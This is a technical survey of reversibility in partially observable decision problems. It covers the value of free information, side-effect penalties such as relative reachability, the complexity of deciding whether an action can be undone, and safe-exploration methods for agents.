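If an agent learns something about a hidden fact that never changes, no policy is certain to restore its earlier belief. The standard result in decision theory is that the earlier belief usually has no value in itself, so losing it is no reason to avoid learning. The agent can follow its old plan without holding its old belief, so free information cannot lower the reward it can expect on average.

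### Why free information does not hurt on average

Suppose an agent can buy a machine part in a sealed packet for 6. The part is worth 16 if it works and nothing if it is broken, and the agent considers both equally likely. Buying gains 10 or loses 6, for an average gain of 2, so the agent should buy. If it can open the packet first at no cost, it will buy a working part and refuse a broken one, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

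I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives in a few lines. Let g(k, j) be the probability of test result k times the expected reward of act j given that result. The two options are then worth

choosing before the test: maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

choosing after the test: Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j)

The second is never smaller, because after each result the agent can still pick the act it would have chosen without the test. It is larger if no single act is best after every possible result. The idea is older than Good's proof. Frank Ramsey sketched it in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) draws attention to a neglected version that Hosiasson published in 1931.

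The argument carries over to POMDPs. A fixed policy's expected reward is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. V\*, the best expected reward from each belief, is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex. An observation can change the belief, but the average of the possible updated beliefs equals the current belief. Because V\* is convex, its average over the updated beliefs is at least its value at the current belief. For the machine part, V\* is the larger of 0 and 16p − 6, where p is the probability that the part works. V\* is 2 at p = 0.5, and it averages 5 over p = 0 and p = 1.

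The words "on average" matter because a single observation can lower the agent's expected reward. If the agent opens the packet and finds a broken part, its expected reward drops from 2 to 0. But the part was already broken, and without looking the agent would have bought it and lost 6, so looking still improved its result.

David Blackwell's work in the 1950s extends the result from having a test or not to comparing two tests. Epstein (1980) explains in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that one test is more informative than another if every user is at least as well off with it, whatever the decision. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when every convex function of the resulting belief has at least as high an average under the more informative test.

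The average version of value return, which compares V\*(b) with the average of V\* over the beliefs that may follow, therefore holds for every free observation. An observation is free if it carries no penalty, takes no time and does not change the hidden state. The result holds even for an error-free observation of a fixed fact, after which the agent cannot return to its old belief. In a POMDP, a separate observation takes a step, and the delay may reduce discounted reward.

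### When an agent does better not to know

According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that the test does not affect anything relevant to the decision, and that the agent is sure it will update correctly and then choose the best act. The first assumption fails in a film scene that Skyrms recalls, where Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

Early information can also destroy insurance. Suppose that in a wet year one farmer will harvest 100 sacks and a neighbor none, and in a dry year the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer values a harvest at the square root of the number of sacks. If the farmers agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth about 7.07. If both hear a reliable forecast first, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each then faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, with an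 average value of 5, the same as 25 sacks for certain. So each would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to keep the forecast secret until they have agreed to share.

Hirshleifer (1971) reached this conclusion for whole markets in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state of the world before they trade. A trader who alone learns the state still gains. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, that trader's expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, while telling a community of identical traders leaves everyone at 9.54. Hirshleifer adds that public information can redirect production to better uses, a benefit that has to be weighed against the lost insurance.

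The farmers would benefit from returning to their earlier beliefs, because they could insure each other again if both forgot the forecast. Since they can't forget it, they have to make the agreement before they hear it. Hirshleifer likewise finds that traders no longer have a reason to oppose the release of information once they have completed their trades.

Opponents who react to what an agent knows create a similar problem. Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2023), in *Information Sharing in Financial Markets*, show that the better informed of two investors can lose by receiving the other's information, because the other investor then trades more aggressively and the market becomes less liquid. A POMDP with a fixed transition function cannot represent these reactions if the agent's knowledge is not part of the state, because the next state depends only on the current hidden state and the action.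 To include them, a modeler has to add the agent's knowledge to the state, which means that looking changes the state, as lighting the match did.

Blinded experiments guard against two failures. In a blinded drug trial, neither the doctors nor the patients know who receives the drug. A patient who knew might feel better for that reason alone, so the knowledge would change the outcome. A doctor who knew might judge the treated patients' progress too generously. Good's proof assumes that the doctor can set the knowledge aside, but people often can't, and readers of the results can't check whether a particular doctor did.

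An agent that overreacts to evidence can lose in the same way. Suppose a free report on the machine part is right only 60% of the time. A report of "broken" leaves a 40% chance that the part works, so buying is still worth 16 × 0.4 − 6 = 0.4. The agent should therefore buy after either report, for an average of 2. If it treats the report as 90% reliable, it will refuse the part after "broken". It then earns 3.6 when the report is "working", which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. An agent that can't correct this habit does better without the report. Skyrms' example is Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to make him forget that the rocks were dangerous and arranged beforehand not to hear it or act on it.

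Some exceptions depend on the theory of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory values an act by what the act is evidence for, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms points out that an agent who follows this theory would refuse a free look inside. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and expecting to do so is evidence that the closed box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, including about agents who look, the evidential value of looking is $101,000 and that of refusing is $900,000. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so it recommends taking both boxes with or without a look, and looking does no harm. Skyrms shows that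 Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities rather than a single one, under existing theories of how they should choose.

Wheeler describes a standard defense of the theorem: apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. This fits the farmers, who lose their insurance, and the investor, who loses through the market's reaction. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, since looking is free and doesn't change what is in the boxes.

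Always collecting more information can be a mistake, even if each piece is free. Skyrms notes that an agent who could always postpone a decision to learn more would never decide at all. An agent that tests the two-lever machine until it is certain has the same problem.

### Waiting before an irreversible action

Physical irreversibility matters more when the agent expects to learn. Suppose a planner can permanently dam a valley now for a payoff of 6. If preserved, the valley will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability. The planner can find out which by waiting one period, but waiting discounts every payoff by a factor of 0.9.

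If the planner learns the valley's value while waiting, it preserves a valley worth 10 and builds the dam, worth 6, in a valley worth 0, for an average of 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 7.2. If it learns nothing while waiting, preserving the valley is worth only 5 on average, so it builds the dam one period late, for 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

| Plan | Present value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 6 |
| Preserve the valley whatever happens | 4.5 |
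| Wait, then choose without new information | 5.4 |
| Wait, learn the valley's worth, then choose | 7.2 |

The planner should wait if it will learn in the meantime, and otherwise build now. Waiting with learning is worth 1.8 more than waiting without it, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning if the decision maker postpones the project. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year developed the idea for decisions about natural environments. They showed that comparing expected costs and benefits as if the choice were now or never undervalues preservation.

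Traeger separates quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which investment theorists use. The latter is the value of the best plan when the agent can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must act now or never. Here it is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. That value is 1.2 here too, because a planner who expected to learn nothing would build at once and receive 6, not 5.4.

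Waiting can be better than building now even if the information is imperfect. If the planner gets a forecast that is right with probability q, waiting is worth 4.5q + 2.7 for any q above 0.6, so it beats building now if q is above about 0.73. If q is at least 0.5 but below 0.6, the forecast adds nothing, because the planner would build regardless of what it predicted.

The dam and the news are both irreversible, but the dam removes the option of preserving the valley, while the news leaves both options open and helps the planner choose between them. The result also depends on how the planner learns. If only building the dam could reveal the valley's worth, waiting would be worth 5.4 and the planner should build now. A small, removable trial dam might then be better than either building the full dam now or waiting.

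### When more learning does not favor caution

Epstein asks whether better information always makes an agent keep more options open. It does when the choice is all or nothing, meaning the agent either waits or takes an irreversible act that settles every later choice. Better information cannot change the value of that act and can only raise the value of waiting, so if waiting was already the better choice, it remains so.

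When the agent chooses how much to commit irreversibly, better information can lead it to commit either less or more. Epstein considers a planner who can turn any share of farmland into highway but can never turn it back. If the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in the two periods, better information leads the planner to pave less, as we would expect. In a second model, a person decides how much of their wealth to spend in each of three periods. Spending is irreversible because spent money can't be saved, yet better information about the return on savings may lead the person to spend more in the first period.

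Better information has two opposing effects on saving. It makes saving more rewarding, because the person can use the wealth better later. It also makes the future more secure, so the person can afford to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses value as spending rises. If it is above 1, the second effect is stronger and better information reduces saving.

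For example, suppose a person has 100 to spend over three equally important periods. Savings keep their value until the second period, and whatever the person saves from then on is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. Epstein's model then gives these amounts saved in the first period:

| Relative risk aversion | Saved if the person will not learn the return before the second choice | Saved if the person will |
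|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The reversal in the last row is small, but it rules out a general law. Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it learns more about the price of its product.

Later work suggests that such failures are less common than Epstein's examples imply. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favors flexibility in more cases than economists had recognized, and always does if information is worth more to an agent with more flexibility. It also confirms that the effect fails if people are sufficiently unwilling to shift spending between periods, as in the last row of the table. An agent designer can therefore rely on the simple argument when the agent faces a single yes-or-no action, such as deleting a file, but has to check it when the agent chooses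 how much of a resource to use up.

### Penalties that charge for looking

Designers sometimes discourage irreversible actions by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues use β times a measure of how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

(1 ÷ |S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

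where |S| is the number of states and R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. It is the average loss of reachability over all states, and gains don't offset losses. A simpler measure asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability increases with the amount of damage.

Krakovna and colleagues define the measure for states that the agent can observe. A designer might extend it to a POMDP by using beliefs as the states, since the agent always knows its own belief. The extension and the calculations below are derivations, not published results. They show that the agent would incur a penalty for making observations.

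In the earlier example, one lever restarts a stopped machine and the other destroys it, and the machine's hidden wiring determines which lever does which. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that an infallible test reveals the wiring and that the agent can stop a running machine again. Seven situations are possible. The machine can be stopped with its wiring unknown, or it can be stopped, running or destroyed with either of the two types of wiring known.

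Before the test, the agent can stay in the first situation with certainty and can reach each of the other six with probability 0.5. After the test reveals type L, it can reach the three type L situations with certainty and the other four not at all. The losses add up to 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the penalty is 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.36. Pulling the wrong lever without a test leaves only one situation reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The test's penalty is therefore about 70% of the penalty for destroying the machine. Under the simpler measure, both penalties would be 1, the maximum.

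This discourages the agent from finding out how to restart the machine. If restarting it earns a reward of 10, an agent with β above 28 will leave it stopped, because the penalty for the test exceeds the reward. If the penalty were based on hidden states instead, testing and then pulling the correct lever would incur no penalty for any β.

A penalty on beliefs can also miss real changes. For example, turning over the coin in the closed box without looking leaves the belief at one half, so the penalty is zero.

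The choice of baseline can make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent the irreversible act of eating it. If the baseline is the starting belief, the agent would have a similar reason to cover its camera, since even information it did not seek would make the old belief unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step. This removes the penalty for information that would have arrived anyway, but not for information the agent deliberately seeks.

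### Charging for damage but not for knowledge

One remedy is to penalize only changes in the hidden state. The agent would calculate relative reachability for each pair of original and current states and average the results using its joint belief over them. Looking would then carry no penalty, and destroying the machine would carry a penalty of 0.33, because two of the six hidden states become unreachable. But the usual definition of reachability assumes a policy with access to the state, so this remedy has the same flaw as judging an action by state-by-state return. Stopping a running machine would not be penalized even if the agent has no test and can only guess which lever restarts it, because under each wiring one of the levers does.

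The other remedy is to require only the average version of value return. If a running machine is worth 100 and the agent has no test, stopping it lowers the expected value from 100 to 50, so the penalty reflects the agent's ignorance. A free look never lowers the expected value, so it incurs no penalty. The remedy's weakness is that value depends on the reward function. Designers add side-effect penalties because a reward function may leave something out, and if it omits a vase, breaking the vase does not change V\*.

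The attainable utility measure, which Krakovna and colleagues compare with their own, addresses this by using many reward functions and averaging the absolute change in the best achievable value over them. Applied to beliefs, it would again penalize looking, and even good news, because any change in value counts. The designer can avoid this penalty by first averaging each reward function's value over the possible observations and then counting only decreases. By Good's theorem, a free observation then incurs no penalty under any of the reward functions, while breaking a vase still does if at least one of them values the vase.

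This second remedy is the better choice if the way back depends on what the agent knows, because it penalizes stopping a machine that the agent doesn't know how to restart. TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, also rejects measuring impact by changes in the world's state. However, if a reward function only counts intact vases, averaging first gives no penalty to an action that is equally likely to break one vase or repair another. To rule out such gambles, a designer must penalize damage in each outcome separately, without also penalizing bad news. One way is to compare each outcome with what the agent could have achieved if it had received the same news without acting.

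## Computational results: how hard it is to find out whether there is a way back

A designer can penalize irreversible damage only if a program can work out whether the agent can get back. If the agent sees the state, standard methods quickly compute its best chance of return. If the state is hidden, a program can still determine whether some policy returns with certainty, although the time required may grow exponentially with the number of states. But no program can determine in every such case whether the agent can return with probability at least 0.5.

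### Reverse plans

*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, by Eiter, Erdem and Faber, considers agents whose plans go wrong. For example, a shopper who has picked up the wrong, more expensive milk can put it back, take the right one and carry on. An agent can recover like this if it has a reverse plan, which for an action A is a fixed sequence of actions that, whenever A leads from a state S to a state S′, always leads from S′ back to S.

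In one example, an agent throws a block that may land anywhere. The agent can undo the throw by carrying the block back to where it came from, without needing to see where it landed. A reverse plan gives known return with p = 1 because, once the agent has executed the plan, every possible original state is paired only with itself. The converse fails, since an agent that peeks at the coin before shaking the box can knowingly restore the coin by peeking and reshaking, although no fixed sequence of actions does this.

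Eiter and colleagues find reverse plans by giving every fact in the description of the world a copy that records its original value. No action changes these copies. A planner then looks for a sequence of actions that, from every possible starting state, ends with each fact equal to its copy. Wherever such a sequence is split, the second part reverses the first.

The search is hard because the question has three layers. The question is whether there is a sequence of actions such that, for every original state and every outcome along the way, there is a next state that lets the sequence continue, with the original state always at the end. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₃ᵖ. The better-known class NP contains questions with one layer, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. For reverse plans of at most polynomial length, Eiter and colleagues prove that the question is complete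 for Σ₃ᵖ, meaning it is as hard as any other in the class. Even checking a proposed reverse action is hard, because n yes-or-no facts allow up to 2ⁿ states and the action has to work from all of them.

Their remedy is to compute reverse plans in advance and store them in a library. An agent that later has to undo a series of actions can assemble a reverse plan from the library in polynomial time, working backwards from the last action. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008), by the same researchers, reports that this takes only linear time in some cases. They also allow reverse plans that work only when the current state and the earlier one meet certain conditions. An agent that cannot see the state can use such a plan only if its belief guarantees that the conditions hold.

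### Undo plans that branch

A fixed sequence is not enough if different states need different repairs. Daum and colleagues give an example in which an action makes the fact p false. Two other actions make p true again, but one also makes q true and the other makes q false. The agent has to use the one that leaves q as it was, so it must look at q before choosing.

Planning researchers call a plan contingent if it can branch on observations. Daum and colleagues turn the question of whether an action can be undone into a contingent planning problem that starts just after the action. For each fact p that the action does not touch, they add three markers:

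- WasT p holds if p was true before the action.
- WasF p holds if p was false before the action.
- Ok p holds if p now has the value it had before the action.

Every Ok marker is true at the start, because the action did not touch the facts they track. If a later step makes p true, Ok p becomes true where WasT p holds and false where WasF p holds. A step that makes p false has the opposite effect. The undo plan may observe the current value of any untouched fact at any time. It succeeds if, when it ends, every Ok marker is true and every fact the action touched is back at its earlier value.

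Some of the values that held before the action follow from its precondition. But if the action sets a fact that its precondition doesn't mention, the overwritten value could have been true or false. Daum and colleagues create a separate planning problem for each combination of these values, so k such facts give 2ᵏ problems. Their Theorem 1 states that the action can be undone from every state in which the agent can take it if and only if all these problems have solutions.

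The theorem is about state-by-state return, since an agent with 2ᵏ undo plans still has to know which one to use. If the agent doesn't know an overwritten value, known return is impossible, because two original states have merged into one. If the action overwrites nothing, and the agent can observe everything the undo plan may observe, a single branching plan works from every state and ends with the agent knowing it is back. State-by-state, single-policy and known return then coincide. A designer could run the same check for an agent with weaker sensors by removing the observations that agent cannot make, although Daum and colleagues did not test this.

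Their satellite example shows how long an undo plan can be. To undo switching off an instrument, the satellite has to switch it on again, but this cancels the instrument's calibration. The satellite must therefore turn to a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back. The turns depend on where it was pointing, so the plan has to branch. The planner took 261 seconds to find a plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations. The planner's input also had to state that the satellite always points somewhere, since the planner would otherwise have looked for a plan that covers the impossible case of a satellite pointing nowhere.

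### Getting back to a state at least as good

Rectifiability, the model for value return, requires only that every fact that was true before the action is true again. Daum and colleagues prove that solving a single planning problem decides whether an action is rectifiable, however many facts it overwrites. One problem is enough because, in the worst case, all the overwritten facts were true, and a plan that makes them all true covers every other case. The plan may still have to observe the untouched facts, because their values determine which actions are available.

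Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability on 35 domains from planning competitions held between 1998 and 2014. The tests produced 48,800 planning problems, and the planner had ten minutes for each. In 9 domains, a simple check of the action descriptions showed that every action was rectifiable. In the remaining 26, the planner found undo plans in 4 domains and proved many actions non-rectifiable in 17. It added little or nothing in 4 others, and it could not read the problems in the last domain because they were too large.

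The method is much faster than checking states one by one. In the cases that the planner solved, an average of 93 untouched facts were relevant, and 93 yes-or-no facts have about 10²⁸ combinations. The planner reached 99% of its negative answers without a full search, mostly within seconds. However, a negative answer means only that the action fails from at least one state, and that state may never occur. In one domain, every action can be undone from every state that can occur, yet the planner reported many of the actions as non-rectifiable.

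If an action can be undone from only some states, a designer will want to know which ones. Daum and colleagues add a costly "give up" action and average the cost over the branches of the plan. If the cost of giving up is high enough, the lowest-cost plan uses that action only where no plan could have undone the original one. A cost that high made the search infeasible, so they set it to 3 and found partial undo plans in five domains. Most of these plans covered half the cases. The averaging treats all outcomes of an observation as equally likely, so the coverage figures are not probabilities.

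Daum and colleagues got the method's best results on a realistic task, a model of 35 operations that administrators use to manage Amazon's cloud servers. It classified all of them correctly in about 16 seconds. Only the operation that creates an autoscaling group could not be undone, though it was rectifiable. An earlier tool had wrongly reported some operations, such as starting a server, as impossible to undo because it considered states that cannot occur.

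### Visible states and random outcomes

For actions with a single outcome, Morak and colleagues showed that deciding reversibility is at least as hard as ordinary planning if reverse plans can have any length. Ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For action templates such as "load any package onto any truck", Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that no algorithm can solve some related problems.

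Med and colleagues classified how hard it is to decide whether actions with several possible outcomes are reversible. Weak reversibility, which requires only a possible way back, remains PSPACE-complete. Strong reversibility, which requires a guaranteed one, is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time. If one policy must work for every original state, the problem is at least that hard, but its exact difficulty is unknown. A program can guess such a policy and check it in exponential time, but it can't solve the problem separately for each original state and combine the results, because the policies can interfere with each other.

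Their proof that strong reversibility is hard turns any planning problem into a question about undoing an action. They add a new state θ and an action "start", which leads from θ to the problem's initial state. Another new action leads from any goal state back to θ. The agent can then undo "start" if and only if it can solve the original problem.

These results measure running time against the size of a compact description, in which n yes-or-no facts describe 2ⁿ states. Results about POMDPs usually measure it against the number of states, which makes problems with a visible state look much easier. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, note that a program can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in an MDP in polynomial time, for example by linear programming. Repeating this calculation for each possible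 original state determines whether state-by-state return is possible at every level p.

### Certain return when the state is hidden

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) call a policy winning if it reaches a target with probability one and enters a bad state with probability zero. Whether a winning policy exists depends only on the support of the agent's belief. For the target, this follows from the argument about averages that Junges and colleagues rely on. The same argument works for the bad states, because an average of probabilities is zero only if every term with positive weight is zero. A program that checks whether a winning policy exists therefore needs only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities.

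This reduces an infinite set of beliefs to a finite graph of supports. From a support B, an action and an observation lead to the set of all states that the action can reach from some state in B while producing that observation. A program can find the winning supports by elimination:

1. Delete every support that contains a bad state.
2. Forbid every action that could lead to a deleted support.
3. For each state in each remaining support, look for a chain of possible transitions to the target that uses only allowed actions. If any state has no such chain, delete the support.
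4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any support that remains, an agent that picks at random among the allowed actions reaches the target with probability one.

In the example of the stopped machine with two levers, the wrong lever destroys the machine. The agent's support contains both types of wiring, so either lever might destroy the machine, and testing is the only allowed action. If the test is right 90% of the time, it leads back to the same support and never starts the machine, so the program deletes the support. If the test is infallible, it leads to a support with one type of wiring, from which one lever is safe, so the program keeps the original support.

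Step 3 has to check every state separately. Suppose an inspection identifies type R wiring half the time and never finds anything if the wiring is type L. The agent wants to reach the support that contains only type R. In the graph, each inspection can lead to that support, so if the edges have fixed positive probabilities, an agent that keeps inspecting gets there with probability one. But in the POMDP, the agent never gets there if the wiring is type L. *Revelations* proves only that if the agent can reach a set of supports with probability one in the POMDP, it can also do so in the graph with fixed positive probabilities on its edges.

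The method also settles three kinds of return with p = 1, although none of these papers uses it for this. For single-policy return, the hidden state must be a pair of the original and current states, and the target is any pair in which the two states are equal. For known return, the target is any support that contains only equal pairs. For belief return to the same support, the target is the original support, and the pairs are unnecessary.

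The drawback is the size of the graph. A POMDP with 30 states has more than a billion supports, and using pairs raises the number of states to 900. Better methods handle many practical cases, but none can be fast on every problem. Carr and colleagues note that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, and some problems in that class provably need exponential time.

### Return with a lower probability

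Computing a probability of return below one is harder still. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, earlier work proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether the highest probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. A program that tries longer and longer policies will eventually find one that succeeds with probability above 1/2, if one exists. If none exists, the program cannot in general stop and conclude this, because a longer policy might still do better.

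Avoiding a state is easier to analyze than reaching one. Fijalkow and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of bad states in every POMDP. Algorithms can also approximate the best discounted reward, because distant rewards add little to the total. But Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, point out that no algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average reward in general.

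Med and colleagues' construction extends the negative result for reaching a target to reversibility. It adds a state θ to a POMDP, with an action "start" that leads from θ to the initial belief. Every target state leads back to θ, so the agent can undo "start" with the same probability as it can reach a target. The agent knows that it started in θ and recognizes θ when it returns, so this probability is the level of single-policy, known and belief return. If the only reward comes from resting in θ, it is also the level of value return. Therefore, for each of these four definitions, no algorithm can decide in general whether it holds at level 0.5, and deciding whether it holds with p = 1 is EXPTIME-hard. This derivation is short but unpublished.

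Even the question of whether an agent can return with probability one can be undecidable if the agent must also stay after returning. *Revelations* notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy will, with probability one, avoid a set of states from some point on. Asking whether the agent can eventually return for good, without having to know when it has, is a question of this form.

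### POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state

These problems become solvable if the agent occasionally learns the exact state. *Revelations* calls a POMDP strongly revealing if every possible transition can also occur with an observation that identifies the new state. Its example is a version of the tiger problem in which listening indicates the correct side 80% of the time, the wrong side 15% of the time and gives an unmistakable answer 5% of the time. An agent that has to leave by the correct door can keep listening until it gets the unmistakable answer, which takes 20 attempts on average, and so succeed with probability one. Without such answers, its probability of success could get arbitrarily close to one but not reach it.

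Asadi and colleagues show that unreliable sensors can have this effect. Suppose each variable of a system has its own sensor, which reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that they all report at once. With three sensors that each work 90% of the time, this happens in about 73% of steps. A sensor that reports wrong values would not satisfy the condition.

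For this class, *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target. Asadi and colleagues prove that approximating the long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete.

Their proof uses end-components of the graph of supports. An end-component is a set of supports, each with a list of allowed actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any support to any other. Suppose the agent can start and stop a machine, or overload it, which may destroy it. The supports in which the machine is running or stopped form an end-component if starting and stopping are the only allowed actions. Overloading is not allowed because it could take the agent outside these supports.

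Asadi and colleagues prove that any state that appears in one of these supports can also be revealed while the agent stays inside the end-component. If the end-component is maximal, meaning no larger one contains it, the agent can also get from certainty about one such state to certainty about any other. In a POMDP with n states, this takes at most n − 1 steps, each with positive probability.

These results imply that an agent that keeps choosing at random among the allowed actions will, with probability one, eventually reach any given state in a maximal end-component and know that it is there. If it knew the original state when it acted and the action was allowed, known return and exact belief return both hold with p = 1. The return may take a long time, since a nine-step path whose steps each have probability 0.1 succeeds on average once in a billion attempts.

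A version of value return also holds. Asadi and colleagues show that the best long-run average reward the agent can earn inside a maximal end-component is the same from every belief there, so no allowed action can lower it. An agent with a poor belief can wait until the state is revealed, catch up with a better-placed agent and then copy it, and the delay does not affect the long-run average.

The condition does not help as much if the agent never knew the original state. An observation that reveals the current state doesn't reveal the original one, so a POMDP whose states are pairs of original and current states is usually not revealing. The agent can avoid this problem by waiting for a revelation before it acts. Revelations also do not create a way back where none exists. For example, an agent may see that it has destroyed the machine but have no way to restore it.

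A weaker condition in *Revelations* requires only that, with probability one, the agent keeps learning the exact state from time to time. The paper proves that under this condition no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can undo an action again and again with only finitely many failures. For example, suppose the agent can lower its chance of failure to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on by waiting longer before each attempt. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one the agent fails only finitely often. The graph of supports misses this policy, because waiting lowers the chance of failure without changing the support.

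Revealing POMDPs also provide a test for non-revealing ones. A program can add a small chance of revealing the state to every transition of any POMDP and then solve the result. If no policy succeeds with probability one even with this help, none does in the original. The test can therefore prove that an agent has no certain way back, but not that it has one.

### POMDPs in which a known state stays known

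Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The number of states in the agent's support therefore never increases, so an agent that knows the state will always know it. The class includes the two-lever machine, because its wiring never changes and the agent can see whether the machine is running. More generally, it includes any problem in which the agent sees everything except which of several fixed environments it is in. It excludes the closed box in which the agent shakes a coin without looking.

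For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target to any desired precision. The algorithm explores beliefs forward from the initial one and keeps a lower and an upper bound on this probability. End-components are the main obstacle, because the agent can stay inside one forever without the bounds getting closer. In some end-components, the agent gradually learns from its observations which group of states it is in, so the algorithm can split the belief by group. In all the others, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs.

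Posterior-deterministic POMDPs suit questions about return better than revealing ones do, because a problem stays in the class when the original state is added to the current state. The original state never changes, so if the next current state is determined, the next pair of original and current states is too. Adding a record of the agent's support also keeps the problem in the class. The algorithm can therefore approximate the best chance of single-policy return, known return or return to the same support, even if the agent never knew the original state. This chance is an average over the possible original states, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety, so it can be high even if the agent never returns from one of them.

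The action to be undone can be random, as long as the later actions meet the condition. For example, the knock that leaves an unseen switch on or off does not meet it, but pressing the switch does, so the algorithm can start from the belief after the knock.

In this class, an agent also cannot regain an old belief after ruling out some of the states it allowed. If an observation reduces the support from five states to four, the support can never return to five, so belief return fails at every positive level. This extends the result for static hidden states to some hidden states that change.

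### Results for each definition

The table combines the published results with the derivations above. It assumes that the agent has unlimited time and that the program's running time is measured against the number of states.

| Definition | Deciding return with p = 1 | Computing the best level of return |
|---|---|---|
| State-by-state return | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Single-policy return | EXPTIME-complete | Impossible in general; possible if revealing with a known original state, or, on average, if posterior-deterministic |
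| Known return | EXPTIME-complete | Impossible in general; possible, on average, if posterior-deterministic |
| Belief return, same support | EXPTIME-complete | Impossible in general; possible, on average, if posterior-deterministic |
| Belief return, exact | EXPTIME-hard, no general algorithm found | Impossible in general |
| Value return | EXPTIME-hard, no general algorithm found | Impossible in general |

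The average version of value return is much easier to check than the version in the table, because the program doesn't have to search for a way back. Since algorithms can approximate discounted values in every POMDP, a program can compare the values before and after the action to within any chosen tolerance, though this may take a long time.

Most of the other questions also become decidable if the agent has to return within K steps, because a program can then check every possible history of that length. The number of these histories grows exponentially with K. Value return still needs a tolerance, because we cannot tell from approximate values whether two beliefs have exactly the same value.

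Exact belief return is the hardest case to settle because it depends on the exact probabilities in the belief, not just on its support. If the hidden state never changes, however, the martingale argument settles the question for p = 1 without a search.

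## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

Exact answers about return are often slow or impossible to compute, so experimenters have used small models, cautious approximations, or estimates that the agent learns from experience. They do not use the five definitions of return, so matching a study to a definition requires interpretation.

### Exploring with a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if a single return policy would bring it home with average probability at least δ. They prove that even deciding whether such an exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check.

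The algorithm replaces the possible worlds with their average. Because the average world can look far too safe, it also adds a charge to each action:

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ Eᵦ[min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′))]

Here P is the true transition probability, which the agent does not know, and p is its average under the agent's belief. The penalty is zero if the action has the same transition probabilities in every possible world, and it becomes more negative the more those probabilities differ. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the chance of getting home calculated from the average world with these penalties is never higher than the average chance under the agent's belief.

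For example, suppose the way home leads through a gate that is permanently open with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently locked. In the average world, each push succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps pushing gets through after 1.25 pushes on average. The penalty for each push is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the expected total penalty is 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.4, and the lower bound on the probability of getting through is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The bound is safe because the true probability is higher, at 0.8, but it puts the probability of failure at 0.4, twice the true value. Half the penalty would give exactly 0.8 here. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

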